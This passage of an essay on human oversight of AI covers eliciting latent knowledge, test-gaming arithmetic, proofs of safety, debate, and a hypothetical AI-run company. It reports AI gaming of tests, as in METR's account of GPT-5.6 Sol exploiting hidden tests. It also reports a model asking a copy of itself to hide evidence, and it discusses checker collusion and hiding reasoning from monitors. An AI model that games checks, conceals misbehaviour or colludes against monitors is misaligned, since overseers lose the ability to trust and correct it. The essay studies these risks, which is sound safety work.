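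A sequence of actions that protects the diamond will look good to the judge, but so will one in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. She can't follow the actions themselves, so she approves both. More cameras would make the trick harder, but a more powerful search might find a way to fool those too.

But the predictor had to take account of the theft to predict the video correctly. It presumably contains the information that the diamond is gone, which Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge. They considered training another part of the AI, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

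The trainers can reward correct answers only when they know those answers themselves. A reporter that translates the predictor's information would do perfectly in training, but so would one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video fools people, and the trainers cannot grade those cases.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe a plausible way for it to produce the wrong reporter. A method that fails this strict standard might still work on real systems. In 2022 the center gave out $274,000 for other people's ideas, but none met that standard.

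### Passing the test without doing the job

An assayer who tests ore for gold may make a mistake, but her test does not change what the ore contains. Training and search are different because they produce designs by keeping whatever passes the test. If there is a way to pass without doing the job, they may find and keep that instead. The risk depends on

share of passing designs that do the job = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

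where *a* is the fraction of all possible designs that pass by doing the job, and *b* is the fraction that pass without doing it.

Suppose that *a* is one in 10,000 and *b* is one in a million. Then about 99 per cent of the designs that pass the test do the job. Now suppose the user asks for something much harder, which only one design in 100 million can do, while the flaw in the test is as easy to exploit as before. Then only about 1 per cent of the designs that pass do the job. This is a particular problem for people who use AI for jobs they cannot do themselves, because those jobs are the hard ones.

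A search can exploit a test without intending anything. In Thompson's search, some early circuits earned points through a quirk in his measurements. Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary time machine that resets the world until it gets the result its user specified. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user specifies that she should be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets the specification even though the machine has no wish to harm her.

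An AI that understood its situation could also cheat deliberately, by recognising a test and behaving well until it was over. People have dealt with opponents who adapt to tests before. Forgers, for example, have put tungsten inside gold bars, which still weigh what they should because tungsten is almost as dense as gold. Dealers can respond by measuring how sound travels through the metal. But dealers are about as clever as the forgers and know what gold and tungsten are, while people checking an AI's designs may have neither advantage.

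AI testers already have to deal with cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results, METR estimates a "50% time horizon", how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

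METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored this behaviour:

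| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this can underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating, and can overrate one whose cheating nobody detected. METR had to rely on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

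METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. According to MIRI's list, training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

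### Judging results instead of designs

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the blog Working Through AI, imagines a future in which people control AI by judging its effects, without understanding how it works. It compares these people to wizards who don't know how their spells work but know what the spells do to the part of the world that concerns them. Judging something is usually easier than producing it, and consumers already judge products they could not make. They can tell whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, for example, without understanding how it does so.

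The reply assumes that the effects people care about will appear where they are looking, and soon enough to act on. Air conditioners are again an example. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher John Wentworth described a serious flaw in the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable machine with only one hose. As he explained in *Preregistration*, such a machine takes in air from the room, cools some of it and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. This lowers the pressure indoors, so hot air from outside leaks in through gaps all over the house. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels the cold air and may not notice the hot air coming in elsewhere.

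The rating is only weak evidence that buyers were fooled. Wentworth himself suspected that some of the reviews were fake, and buyers may have preferred a cheaper or simpler machine even if they knew about the flaw.

The fluid inside refrigerators did much more harm. From the 1930s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed much safer than the poisonous or flammable gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would break up high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Millions of owners could never have discovered this from how well their refrigerators cooled, but Molina and Rowland did because they had a theory of how the molecules would behave in conditions that no refrigerator test had covered.

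Governments then had time to phase out CFCs. Yudkowsky worries most about plans whose failure would leave nobody able to try again. A small trial first would expose many ordinary faults, such as a drug being poisonous, but not an AI that behaves well because it can tell the trial is small.

### Demanding proofs of safety

People could also refuse to use a design unless the AI proves that the design is safe in some stated respect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general way to do this, which requires a mathematical model of the world, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks the proof, much as a proof assistant does. The AI that produces the design can be completely opaque.

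Consider a pump that gives insulin to a person with diabetes. The AI might have to prove that

insulin delivered in any hour ≤ the limit, for every possible sensor reading

Such a proof would cover readings that nobody had tested, but it would not show that a doctor had chosen the right limit for the patient or that the motor would respond correctly to the software's commands.

Engineers have already faced this problem. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, the central part of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed that many modern processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. The proof was still correct, but people who relied on seL4 to keep secrets needed other protection.

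It is much harder to state that a drug will harm nobody, because scientists have no mathematical model of a whole human body, let alone of a society affected by a new policy. An AI might build a better model, but people would then have to check it, which could be as hard as checking the drug. Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow limits, such as how much power a machine can draw or which computers a program can contact. People who allowed only actions with such proofs would give up some of the AI's help.

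### AIs that explain and criticise

A good teacher could explain the air conditioner to Yudkowsky's medieval people. He could put tinder in a narrow tube and push in a tight piston so quickly that the tinder caught fire, which would show them that squeezing a gas heats it. From there he could explain the rest of the machine one experiment at a time. An AI might teach people about its own designs in the same way, and other AIs could check what it told them for mistakes.

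In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows much less than they do. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. They tested a simple version in which the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two AI players took turns choosing pixels to support their claims.

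The players in that experiment could choose which pixels to reveal, but they could not lie about them. Debate therefore depends on an argument about a complicated design eventually reaching something the judge can check. The piston experiment meets that condition, but a claim about how an entire economy will respond in twenty years probably does not.

Using several AIs also assumes that they will make different mistakes. If each of three checkers misses a certain flaw one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share a blind spot, that can rise to almost one time in ten. KataGo and Leela Zero were separate Go programs, yet the same amateur beat both with the ring attack. In *What Success Might Look Like*, the AIs that check a company's plans come from a different company, partly because models seem to accept their own output too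 readily. Using another company's AIs is sensible, but they may still have learned from much the same data.

The checkers might also cooperate with the AI they are checking. In an example from MIRI's list, an AI that wants to make staples designs a tiny machine, and another AI that wants to make paperclips has to check it. The designer could promise to share the universe with the checker in return for approving the machine. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced AIs could read each other's code and confirm that such promises were binding. Nobody has shown that they could do this reliably, but some existing systems have already tried a cruder kind of cooperation. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

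Human checkers also have limits. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The owner who does not understand her company

In *What Success Might Look Like*, a woman called Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research she cannot follow. One copy of SuperMind, called Bob, spends the night preparing models and demonstrations for her. She questions him for several hours in the morning and then makes the main decisions. She doesn't understand the equipment in the huge data centre her company is building under a mountain range, but she knows what it is for and how it will affect people.

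The comparison is attractive because owners already control companies they do not understand. A shareholder in an airline need not know how to fly. She relies on auditors, regulators and courts, and can join other shareholders in voting to replace the managers. These protections sometimes fail, as at Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its debts. But months before the bankruptcy, a few investors and journalists became suspicious after reading its published accounts. They could do this because Enron's managers were no more intelligent than these readers and had to describe the business in terms that other people understood.

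Alice has no such advantage over SuperMind. A human employee called Charlie questions the AIs about their work, but the essay's author admits that Charlie would never catch one that wanted to deceive him, so other AIs would have to. The author also assumes that people have already solved the main technical and political problems, that almost all powerful AIs have learned to want honest human feedback, and that a worldwide institution sets their rules. Even then, the system would eventually fail if people like Alice stopped taking their work seriously.

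Under those assumptions, Alice can be in charge without being an expert, because she chooses the goals and can reject plans whose effects she dislikes. The essay is meant to describe a future worth aiming for, so it does not explain how anyone would know the assumptions were true. Alice learns about the company mostly from Bob's demonstrations, just as the SmartVault's judge depends on the camera. She is really in control only if somebody has good reason to believe Bob reports honestly, and they would need to establish this while AI systems were still weak enough for people to catch them lying.
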